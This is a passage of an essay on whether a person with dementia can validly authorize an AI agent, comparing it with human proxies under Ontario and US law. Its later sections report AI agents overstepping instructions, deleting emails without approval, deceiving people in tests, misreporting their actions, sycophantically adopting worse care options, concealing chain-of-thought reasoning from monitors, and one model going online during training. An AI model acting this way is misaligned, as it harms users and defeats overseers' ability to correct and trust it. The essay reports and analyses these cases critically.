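An assessor checking whether the woman with gangrene can authorize a dot might start with the questions that suit her daughter, such as "Does it care about you?" and "Who is it to you?" She can answer both about her daughter from decades of experience. The first question has no useful answer for the dot, and her answer to the second may go out of date because a provider can change the AI model without changing the name.

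The first question comes from Ontario's test for appointing a proxy for personal care, and the second comes from the uniform act's test. Legislators wrote both tests for human delegates, and neither law lets her appoint software. Applying the tests to a dot is therefore only an analogy, but it shows the assumptions behind them.

### Does it care about her?

Suppose an assessor applying Ontario's test asks a woman whether her AI agent cares about her, and she says, "No, it's a computer program." She is probably right, and her answer shows that she can tell whether a delegate is concerned for her, as the test requires. She could still appoint the agent, believing that it doesn't care about her. The test normally protects people because someone who can tell who cares about her will usually choose one of those people. If all the candidates are AI agents, this ability doesn't help her choose.

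She might answer that the dot loves her. An assessor might count this against her, but the mistake is easy to make about software. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that assistants built for advice, companionship or support express attentiveness, constancy and concern by design, and so invite users to rely on them. A daughter can fake concern too, but visiting every day for years takes a lot of effort. A dot can produce kind words for millions of users with almost no effort, so those words are weak evidence of concern. Even a user with an excellent memory has little better evidence.

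A user who believes a human is typing the replies still clearly fails Ontario's test. Apart from that case, the test has no real application to an AI agent, because it cannot separate users who choose well from users who choose badly.

### The same name, a different model

The Uniform Law Commission's test, which concerns the delegate's identity and relationship to the principal, works a little better. For a dot, the woman might say, "It's the assistant from the company I pay every month." That answer is correct, and a user who thinks the dot is her grandson would fail the test. But she can infer a good deal about how someone is likely to treat her from knowing that the person is her daughter, and much less from knowing that she is a company's customer.

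It is also unclear what she has identified as "Dot". Her daughter's name, conduct and legal duties all belong to one person, whereas "Dot" names a product, a model produces most of its behaviour, and any legal duties fall on a company. She may recognize the product every morning without knowing that the model has changed.

By law, a human proxy cannot be quietly replaced by someone else acting under the same name. In Ontario, an appointment ends when the proxy dies, resigns or becomes incapable, unless another proxy was already acting jointly or the principal named a substitute. A proxy who resigns must give the principal a copy of the resignation.

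A daughter usually changes gradually, and if a stroke altered her overnight, the family would probably notice. A developer can replace an AI agent's model overnight and keep the same name and friendly manner, so users may not notice. The new model may well be better, so banning updates would be a poor solution. Lange would instead require developers to announce important changes in advance, explain them in terms that matter to users, and allow a reasonable transition period. He would also have developers review how each important revision would affect the relationship that users have invested in.

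Notice of a new model helps only people who can use it. The woman with gangrene would soon forget an email about the change, so someone else would have to receive it and decide whether she should keep the dot.

Perhaps she appoints the company, which stays the same through every update, as a trust company does when its staff change. This is the best answer to the identity problem, but it weakens her evidence, because her good experiences last year were with an earlier model and she knows little about the company apart from its product.

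### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trust, for Baier, means depending on another person's goodwill, typically by giving that person discretion over something one cares about. Appointing a proxy fits this description well. Baier also thought an account of trust should not require concepts an infant lacks. If she is right, a woman who has lost much of her reasoning can still trust her daughter.

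In *In AI We Trust* (2020), Mark Ryan argued that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, because the systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what they do.

Neither philosopher was writing about capacity, but the distinction matters for it because Navin and colleagues' case for an easy test rests partly on trust. If a user can rely on a dot but not trust it, she needs the evidence people want about a machine, such as how often it fails at a task and how much a failure would harm her. Weighing that evidence is closer to deciding about an operation than to naming a daughter as her proxy.

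C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that trust does not require goodwill. A climber who trusts her rope climbs without questioning whether it will hold. People trust their phones and search engines in the same way, and can feel betrayed when these fail. On this account, a user can trust an AI agent.

That would not be enough to justify an easier test. People can take the attitude Nguyen describes towards a rotten rope. A sensible climber stops questioning her rope after she has checked it, and starts again if she sees it fray. The woman with gangrene cannot remember what her dot did yesterday, and that may be why she does not question it. Whether or not her attitude counts as trust, an assessor needs to know whether it would change if the delegate started to treat her badly. She has a lifetime of practice at noticing when people treat her badly, but almost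 none with software.

### What each principal has to go on

The mother has seen her daughter in situations that nobody arranged as a test. Perhaps the daughter sat up with her sick father, or returned money she could have kept. The evidence is patchy and old, but it covers many kinds of situation and includes times when the daughter gave something up to do the right thing.

A dot's user can judge it by her own experience, other people's reports and the provider's claims. She mostly sees results, such as a refund that arrived, and rarely sees the options the dot passed over. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of Alexa for Shopping, an AI agent that recommends and buys products. According to the paper, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether its recommendations put users' interests ahead of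 profit margins and advertising. The paper also points out that an AI agent with access to many parts of a person's life could infer cognitive decline that she never mentioned. Its provider might then know more about her condition than she does, while she knows very little about the provider.

Riedl and Desai point out that the user also cannot easily see whose instructions or preferences guide the agent. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, those of developers who build on it second, and the user's third. A company can put its instructions in a hidden text that the model receives along with the user's request. Training can have a similar effect. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a phonograph under $500. The agent finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive, because its seller opposes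 animal cruelty and the agent's training favoured that cause. The user has no reason to complain, because she got what she asked for.

A long record of good results is still evidence, but only about similar tasks. Suppose a dot has handled 300 refunds without a serious mistake. By a statistical rule of thumb, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. That assumes the next task is another refund and the same model handles it. If the provider changed the model after the first 200, only the last 100 count, and the limit rises to 3/100, or 3%. If the next task is selling her house, the refund record puts no limit on the failure rate.

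No one has watched the daughter do anything 300 times, and she has probably never had to decide about an amputation, so her mother has to reason from character. If the daughter put her father first when he was ill, she will probably put her mother first too. People often trust this kind of reasoning too much. A daughter who is wonderful with shopping and birthdays may panic in a hospital. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of American schoolchildren and found that honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another.

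Even so, moving from easy tasks to hard ones is safer with the daughter. She wants her mother to be well in both cases, and the surgeon can supply the medical knowledge she lacks. An AI agent may be helpful with a small task simply because nothing in its training or instructions conflicts with helping. A harder task often involves wider access and more steps, so the agent has more ways to finish it that the user would never have allowed.

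Genasci Smith and colleagues report two examples. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta said that her AI agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases (about 16%), including attempts to deceive real people. That rate does not apply to a dot paying the phone bill, because the cases were not a sample of household errands. The deleted emails are more relevant to ordinary users, since the researcher gave a clear instruction and knew far more about such systems than most people.

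Outside testing could provide some of the evidence that users lack. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a legal framework for evaluating AI agents, includes 40 scenarios about duties to consumers, which its developers ran in April 2026. A tester can repeat the same conflict of interest many times and see what the agent does, which a human proxy would be unlikely to tolerate. But the results apply only to the version tested, and a user with dementia would need someone to find and interpret them.

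### Appointing an institution

People can appoint delegates they don't know at all, so personal knowledge cannot be essential. In Ontario, a person can name the Public Guardian and Trustee, a public official, as her proxy for personal care or property without having met anyone in the office. The official must agree in writing before she signs.

Under the same Act, anyone paid to provide her with health care, or with "residential, social, training or support services", cannot be her proxy for personal care unless he is her spouse, partner or relative. This rule excludes some people who may know her very well, such as a care worker who has washed and fed her for five years and may understand her better than her children do.

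The Uniform Law Commission's act has a narrower prohibition. If a patient lacks the capacity to make health care decisions, the owners, operators, employees and contractors of the nursing home where she lives cannot act as her proxy, with exceptions for family. The drafters explain that residents tend to become highly dependent on the home and its staff, so the proxy should be independent of the home. They add that the excluded people are not inherently suspicious and may form strong, caring bonds with residents.

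Knowing the delegate is therefore neither necessary nor enough. The difference seems to be whose interests the delegate has to protect. If the woman's care is poor, her proxy may need to complain about the home or move her out of it, and a care worker would have to act against his employer to do so. The Public Guardian and Trustee does not have this conflict of interest. The legislature also chose this official as a suitable proxy, so Ontario residents do not each have to investigate the office.

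Ontario's test about genuine concern still applies when someone appoints the Public Guardian and Trustee. The official presumably meets it through professional duty, since affection for a stranger is unlikely. The best argument for supporters of AI agents is that if a conscientious office can have genuine concern for a person, perhaps a company that must act in her interests can too, through the software it runs.

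At present, though, a commercial AI agent looks much more like the paid care provider. The user pays a subscription, and the company gains if she stays and uses the product more. She may come to depend on it for her bills, her post and her shopping. If she wants to complain about the dot or switch to a rival, she may ask the dot itself for help. A dot that reminds her to take her pills and keeps her company nearly fits Ontario's wording about social and support services. Leaving a dot is probably easier than leaving a nursing home, provided the user notices that she should.

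AI agents compare better with human proxies when the task is managing money. The closest human equivalent of an AI agent that shops and pays bills is a paid proxy for property. Ontario's bar on paid providers covers only personal care, and a proxy for property may take a yearly fee from the property he manages. But the principal has to pass the longer capacity test for property, and other people can check on the proxy. She, her dependants, the Public Guardian and Trustee and certain creditors can ask a court to examine his accounts, and the court may suspend or end his power.

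### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Several writers and at least one American senator want to require AI agents or their providers to be loyal to users. That would make a dot less like the care worker and more like the Public Guardian and Trustee. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that this duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy conversational AI. He rejects the objection that AI is a tool and can no more be loyal than a hammer can, because conversational AI, unlike a hammer, plays the part of an adviser.

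The proposals differ in who would owe the duty and when:

| Proposal | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Riedl and Desai | Developers, by training AI agents to be loyal | The agent buys things for a user |
| Erickson | Companies that design and deploy conversational AI | The system presents itself as an adviser |
| Lange | Whoever controls training, monitoring and revisions | The design invites users to rely on it over time |
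| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers | A consumer delegates a task, especially in finance or health care |
| Senator Mark Warner | AI agents and, in effect, their providers | A user authorizes the agent to deal with a large online platform |

Lange's version would help a user who cannot detect harm, because a developer could breach it without causing any. He compares such a developer to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits. She has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgment while she has that interest. A developer with a similar conflict should eliminate it or, failing that, keep it from influencing decisions that affect users. A developer that can do neither must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks such conflicts are harder to deal with in AI than in financial advice. An adviser's commission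 is separate from her advice, but a company may train its model towards the same measures of engagement that bring in revenue.

Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that telling users about conflicts of interest is not enough, because disclosure works only if a consumer has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if she dislikes the terms. The woman with gangrene lacks at least the attention and the skill.

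The proposal closest to becoming law is the AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner (2026) says it would give AI agents a duty of loyalty to their users in areas such as shopping, personal finance and travel booking. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the draft Warner released in June. Platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to admit the AI agent a user chose. The agent would have to keep records the user could see, and it could not benefit itself at the user's expense or pass its authority to another agent without the user's express permission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner introduced the bill on 21 July and that it was pending in a Senate committee, though Genasci Smith and colleagues still described it as a discussion draft in August.

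Users could not waive these duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a confused user could not give up her protection by clicking "agree." The firm also says the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, and the firm mentions no special rule for users who lack capacity. The duties could conflict for such a user, because an AI agent would have to follow her directions and also avoid harm it could reasonably foresee. If she tells it to buy the $9,000 piano, it may be unable to do both.

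The bill would let independent bodies certify AI agents. A user would then have less need to judge an agent's loyalty herself, much as a person who names the Public Guardian and Trustee doesn't need to know the official. But the certificate would have to be reliable, and Goodman warns that keeping AI agents faithful, and checking that they have stayed so, is a very hard technical problem. Certification would also create a legal presumption that the provider had complied. A user who thought her certified agent had cheated her would have to overcome that presumption, perhaps with records she couldn't understand.

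## Does it matter that the principal cannot inspect the delegate's judgment?

The woman with gangrene couldn't see how an AI agent reaches its decisions, even if it were certified, but she can't see how her daughter reaches hers either, and nobody thinks this should stop her from appointing her daughter. Opacity is a reason to ask more of someone who authorizes an AI agent only if software is opaque in some way that people are not.

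Inspecting a delegate's judgment might mean reading the reasoning behind a choice, predicting the choice, or checking the result. The reasoning of both human and AI delegates is hard to read, and both are mediocre at working out what a patient wants. The clearest differences between them are in the results. An AI agent may do things that nobody authorized, report them inaccurately, and repeat the same mistake for thousands of users.

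### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

A daughter who follows substituted judgment has to work out what her mother would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well people do this. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke. They then asked each patient's surrogate, either a chosen proxy or the next of kin, to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

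Proxies chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, so choosing a proxy does not, on average, make a patient's doctors more likely to learn what she would have wanted. The average may hide cases like that of the woman with gangrene.

The review also found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not, but that finding is less secure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers studies that asked about cognitive impairment, where the median accuracy was 71%. In one, from 1994, earlier discussion was associated with markedly better predictions, and in another, from 1997, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient talk about her values.

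*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over. Each participant predicted a partner's answers to questions about the end of life, and the partner answered the same questions. While 8% were wrong about whether the partner would want life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery, 27% were wrong about resuscitation and 42% about how much the partner cared where he or she died. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Confident participants scored higher, but only by about half a point on three treatment questions.

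Percentages like these can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and the surrogates were right in 96% of cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right in 97.5% of cases.

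Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, on which perfect agreement scores 1. The surrogates also said "yes" 195 times, so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025, or about 95.1%, of cases. That gives

kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

which is poor. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and describes surrogates in general as no more reliable than chance. This is probably too sweeping, because if surrogates were only guessing, the confident partners in the Swiss study would not have done better than the others.

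The same paper cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in ways nobody could have predicted. Most studies of surrogates compare answers the patient and surrogate give at about the same time, so in practice these changes would add to the errors those studies find.

All this research tests whether the delegate can predict the principal. Inspection concerns whether the principal can predict the delegate, and the evidence on that is indirect. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. To predict her daughter's decision, the mother would therefore need to know what her daughter would want for herself. Meier's couples were often wrong about this kind of preference, even though they had lived together.

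### How well software predicts them

A computer program might instead predict a patient's choice from the preferences of similar people, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) proposed in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* They did not yet have the data to build the program, so they tested a crude rule. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she does not want it otherwise. It uses no information about the patient except her medical outlook.

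According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their "patient preference predictor" would use large surveys to link treatment choices with traits such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first version built with machine learning. The study used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of data in a medical record, and a third used fuller information about personal preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

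In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from 2023. They created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments, weighing survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20.

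| Predictor | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The 2007 rule, for life-saving treatment | 78.5% | Surrogates in the same scenarios: 78.4% |
| Machine learning, for resuscitation | Up to 70.6% | Always guessing "yes": about 63% |
| GPT-4, for cancer treatment | 70.5% | Tossing a coin: 50% |

The 63% is the share of Meier's participants who wanted resuscitation. They came from the same Swiss survey but not an identical sample, so the comparison is rough. If the comparison is about right, machine learning was seven or eight percentage points more accurate than guessing that everyone wanted resuscitation. The 2007 rule scored higher mainly because its scenarios were easier, as the surrogates' score on them shows. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence about current AI models, which may do better, and about living patients, who may be less consistent than artificial ones.

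*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement among people who tried an AI agent that represents their values in planning future care. This figure isn't comparable with the 68% for surrogates, who had to predict answers they had not seen. People who can still speak for themselves can also correct an AI agent, which the woman with gangrene may be unable to do.

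Researchers disagree about whether more personal data would help. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed training a language model on a patient's digital traces, such as her social media posts, to address the worry that statistics about other people are the wrong basis for a decision that should reflect her own values. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* supports the approach, since human surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* agrees that relying on such statistics is a problem but rejects the proposed solution. A daughter could also read her mother's old messages herself and say which ones had persuaded her.

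Surrogates seem to want this kind of help without giving up the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported the idea of a predictor but thought surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests.

So inaccuracy about a patient's wishes does little to distinguish a software delegate from a human one. The law lets the woman appoint a daughter who may get one question in three wrong. It would be inconsistent to set a higher threshold for appointing software only because it makes about as many mistakes.

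But a predictor gives an estimate and leaves the decision to someone else, whereas an AI agent talks with its user and acts on the conversation. The conversation adds a source of error. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI models that advise on care, using written cases in which one option was worse than another. By the fifth exchange, the models had switched to the worse option in 14.5% of cases when the user expressed no preference and in 45.3% when a patient said she preferred it. A caregiver's preference had almost the same effect, raising the rate from 15.2% to 44.7%.

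The woman thinks her foot is only bruised. Her daughter will probably argue with her about it. An AI model may come to agree with whatever she keeps telling it, as relatives sometimes do. Its choice would then be easy to predict, but because it had adopted her view instead of assessing the injury independently.

### Do AI agents keep to what they were authorized to do?

Knowing roughly how a delegate will choose is little use if the delegate also does things outside its task. The daughter might make a poor decision about the amputation, but her mother can be fairly sure she won't sell the house to pay for a better surgeon.

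OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope. In realistic tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to cause data loss or take actions such as unauthorized transactions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour.

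The company made these comparisons between two of its own products. Without knowing the other product's rate, a user told that Astra's is half as high cannot work out how often an AI agent built on Astra would overstep while paying her bills. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a less favourable result from the UK AI Security Institute, which found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better in office work, which is closer to household errands, and worse in a contest between computer systems.

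A new version can also be worse than the one it replaces. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. At times it also failed to report accurately what it had or had not done.

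OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Developers want a model that stays within its scope but does not give up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" but worse at asking before acting. A person who delegates to save time wants both qualities, and she cannot tell from a finished errand which one her AI agent relied on.

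Some human proxies also exceed their authority, and some steal. Their rates of misconduct are hard to compare with those of AI agents because nobody tests relatives on thousands of tasks before a patient appoints them. Software has the advantage that it can be tested this way, and testing led OpenAI to withhold a model. But users depended entirely on the company to run the tests and act on the results.

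### Can anyone read the reasoning?

An AI agent is in one respect easier to inspect than a daughter acting as proxy. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and other people or programs can read them. Others can see a daughter's reasoning only as far as she describes it, and she may not mention, or even notice, how much her own wishes influenced her.

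The chain of thought is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing, and OpenAI's overview reports that it has become less dependable. Astra has more control over what it writes there than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes did. The company's fuller safety document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change in monitorability a "substantial decrease" from earlier models.

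OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide what it was doing, and says it has seen no evidence of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. A model that can conceal its reasoning on request does not necessarily do so during ordinary tasks, such as booking a train.

The trend still worries many researchers. A mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that Astra's design lets it do more of its processing before it writes anything. Several safety experts fear that other companies will take this approach further, until no human can follow a model's reasoning steps.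 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping these steps readable.

Few users would read pages of an AI agent's written reasoning. The provider is the main reader, and OpenAI says it now monitors all the tool-using work that outside customers give Astra. Families have no comparable way to monitor a human proxy. This monitoring protects a user with dementia as much as any other user. If the written reasoning becomes less informative, all users lose this protection, including the user with dementia, who never knew she had it.

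### What a capacity test cannot fix

A capacity test separates people who have some ability, such as recognizing a daughter and knowing that she will decide, from people who lack it. The test can therefore protect people only from dangers that this ability helps them avoid, and the ability doesn't help anyone avoid hidden faults in a delegate's reasoning. A retired judge with an excellent memory is no more able than the woman with gangrene to see why a dot passed over a cheaper internet plan. If an assessor approves the judge and turns the woman away, the judge still gets a dot with the same faults.

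Suppose 100 people want to authorize the same AI agent, and each faces a 5% chance of a serious mistake that no user could detect. About five of them will suffer one. A strict test that rejects 60 people cuts the expected number to two, but so would rejecting 60 people at random. Either method prevents about three mistakes by refusing the agent to 60 people, about 57 of whom would not have suffered one.

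This argument does not come from the literature on capacity, but it follows from what a capacity test does. It implies that the remedy should apply to the delegate. Developers can improve the model, payment systems can enforce limits, and independent testers can look for faults. If the faults are too dangerous for some task, such as consenting to surgery, they are too dangerous for the judge as well, and the law should bar AI agents from that task whoever the principal is.

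The law already deals with unsuitable delegates by restricting who can be appointed. Ontario bars paid care workers even if the client clearly understands the conflict of interest, and the uniform act requires a health care proxy to be a human being. Neither law sets a harder test for the principal.

One objection is that a capacity test not only prevents harm but also helps ensure that a person who takes a risk has really accepted it. Patients can validly consent to a drug even if nobody fully understands how it works, provided they know it may have side effects. The judge might likewise know that his dot can go wrong in ways he won't see, and decide that the convenience is worth the risk. The woman may not know that the risk exists, in which case she hasn't accepted it.

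The principal's inability to inspect the delegate's judgment matters, but it supports only a modest requirement. Ontario's test for granting a power of attorney for property requires the principal to appreciate that her proxy could misuse his authority, but not to be able to detect the misuse. By analogy, a user might have to know that an AI agent can make serious mistakes without telling her. She can understand that without knowing how the software works.

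### Noticing a bad result and stopping it

The argument so far concerns mistakes that no user could detect, but some users could detect many others. The judge may see an unfamiliar charge on his bank statement, remember that he never asked for a piano, and cut off the dot's access. The woman might do none of these things. In that case, although neither can see inside the software, its opacity is worse for her than for him, because he can notice some of its mistakes and stop it from making more.

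Suppose an AI agent makes ten harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks. If the judge catches six of them in time and the woman catches one, four still harm him and nine still harm her. A test that distinguishes between them now identifies the person who faces more than twice as much harm, which a lottery could not do.

The uniform act seems to reflect a difference of this sort. Its bar on choosing nursing-home staff as proxies applies only to residents who lack the capacity to make health care decisions, perhaps because a resident who has that capacity can watch how her proxy behaves and replace him.

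But a user only needs to remember roughly what she asked for, recognize a result that doesn't fit, and know how to stop the AI agent or whom to call. An engineer who understands language models but never opens his bank statements may catch fewer mistakes than a bookkeeper who has no idea what a language model is. Testing users on how AI works would rank these two in the wrong order.

Someone else can also supply the missing ability. If the daughter reads her mother's statements every week and catches six mistakes out of ten, four remain, the same number as for the judge. British Columbia's requirement of a monitor reflects a similar idea. So if a user fails a test of whether she can notice mistakes and stop the agent, giving her a helper may be better than refusing to let her delegate.

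Even capable users catch fewer mistakes than they might expect. A user who asks her AI agent what it did today depends on an honest answer, and inaccurate reports were one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. A bank statement is better evidence because it comes from someone else. A user is also unlikely to complain about a mistake if the agent has come to agree with her own bad idea, because the result will look to her like good service.

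Another problem is the delay in catching mistakes. In September one of OpenAI's research models went online during training, although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's report on the paused release, the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had professionals and monitoring software. A person who checks her own accounts on Sundays would learn of a bad purchase days afterwards, though she could often return the item.

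Checking a delegate's results works for refunds and groceries because mistakes show up and somebody can usually correct them. An amputation cannot be undone, and nobody may ever learn if the patient would have wanted it, whether her daughter or software made the choice. The patient's protection is that the surgeon can question her daughter before the operation. An AI agent that deals with the hospital by message could weaken that check, unless the surgeon insists on speaking to a person.

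### One mistake in many homes

When a daughter misjudges her mother's wishes, she harms one patient. Thousands of people may use the same AI model, so a fault in it can harm them all.

If 100,000 users each face a 1% daily chance of a harmful mistake, and the mistakes are independent, as they roughly are among human proxies, about 1,000 people suffer one each day, and the number hardly varies. If all the mistakes instead come from a single fault that appears on one day in 100, nobody suffers one on the other 99 days, and all 100,000 people do on the day of the fault. Each user's risk is 1% a day in both cases, so an assessor who interviews users one at a time could not tell the two cases apart, however strict the test. Only someone who can see the whole system, such as the provider or a regulator, can do that.

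Shared mistakes can also repeatedly affect the same sort of person. The 2007 rule predicts that nobody wants life-saving treatment if it would leave them in a permanent coma. In a national survey that Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would be wrong about every patient who did want such treatment, in every hospital that used it. Relatives make many mistakes as well, but a man who knows his brother's religious views might correctly predict what his brother would want.

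*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) raises this problem for software that would make, or help make, decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which the paper attributes partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences in what people want. A model trained mainly on data from white patients might recommend these orders too often for other patients while still appearing accurate overall. Some of the surrogates who supported preference predictors also worried about this for minority groups, and feared that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care.

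One advantage of a shared fault is that a developer can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do for 100,000 daughters. Users also protect one another. If a dot starts paying the same phone bill twice, thousands of people will notice and complain, and the correction will reach the woman with gangrene even if she never looks at her account.

That protection fails for mistakes that affect only confused users. An AI agent that gives in when its user insists on a bad idea will do little damage to people who seldom insist on one. The judge will never pay $9,000 for a piano he believes costs $200, so his satisfaction with his dot isn't evidence that hers is safe. To find these faults, a provider would have to test its AI agents with the sort of instructions a person with dementia might give.

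## What happens when the principal can no longer supervise?

A health care proxy usually starts work when the patient can no longer decide. An AI agent normally starts while its user can still read her bank statement and disconnect the agent, and her safety depends partly on her continued ability to do both. If she develops dementia, she may lose that ability around the time a proxy would take over. The law has rules for what a human delegate may do then, but an AI agent keeps acting until somebody stops it.

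### Ordinary authority ends, durable authority continues

In ordinary agency law, the principal stays in charge throughout. According to a Restatement comment that Desai and Riedl quote, her right of control presupposes that she can assess the delegate's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, calls the delegate an extension of the principal, whereas a trustee substitutes for the person he serves. The delegate must interpret his instructions as he reasonably thinks the principal would wish when he acts. If a neighbour is selling the principal's car for her and she no longer knows what a sale is, she has no present wish for him to follow.

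Under section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity to do something ends her delegate's authority to do it for her. A neighbour acting as her delegate may still buy her milk even if she can no longer understand a sale of shares. The delegate's authority ends only when he has notice that her loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. A week of delirium in hospital therefore does not end his authority, and a neighbour who is unaware of her decline can go on paying her bills.

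An earlier, harsher version of the Restatement gave incapacity the same effect as the principal's death for as long as the incapacity lasted, according to the law article *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*. Meiklejohn, writing about property in the Indiana Law Journal, argues that a delegate should have no authority once the principal cannot understand and approve or disapprove of the delegate's actions. That rule would protect the principal from an unsupervised delegate, but it would also stop an honest one when she needs him most.

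The durable power of attorney is the exception that solves this problem. The Restatement allows a written document to keep a delegate's authority in force after the principal loses capacity, or to start it then. Under the Virginia Code, the principal's incapacity ends a power of attorney only if the power is not durable. Both the Virginia Code and the Maine Legislature's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority* also keep the delegate's authority from expiring with time, unless the document provides otherwise. An expiry date could defeat the purpose, since a principal who has lost capacity cannot renew the power.

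Some states add a safeguard. Section 709.2109 of the Florida Statutes, for example, suspends a delegate's authority as soon as anyone asks a court to find the principal incapable. If the delegate is the principal's parent, spouse, child or grandchild, the authority continues unless someone also files a separate sworn motion.

A user could write that her dot may keep paying her bills after she loses capacity, but the durable exception probably would not apply, because it preserves the authority of a legal person who owes her duties, and the dot is not one. The rules about notice also fit software badly. Suppose she tells the dot that she can't remember what her savings account is for. The provider's computers have stored the message, but if no employee has read it, it is unclear whether the company has notice.

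### Authority that stops when the patient objects

The Uniform Law Commission's 2023 act lets a proxy's authority start, stop and start again. Suppose the woman with gangrene has appointed her daughter. The daughter can consent to the amputation once a qualified professional has examined her mother and found her unable to make that decision. Someone must tell the mother about this finding as soon as reasonably feasible. If she objects to the finding, even by a gesture, her daughter's authority stops. It resumes if a second professional or a court confirms the finding.

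In an emergency, the first finding still counts despite the objection, but the section on proxies' powers doesn't repeat this exception. On a literal reading, the mother would count as unable to decide while her daughter still had no power to decide for her. A hospital can avoid the problem by having a second professional examine her at once.

If a patient asks for life-sustaining treatment, others need a court's ruling to withhold it on the basis of a finding of incapacity, even if two professionals have made that finding. The drafters did not want anyone to remove such treatment over a patient's current opposition without a hearing.

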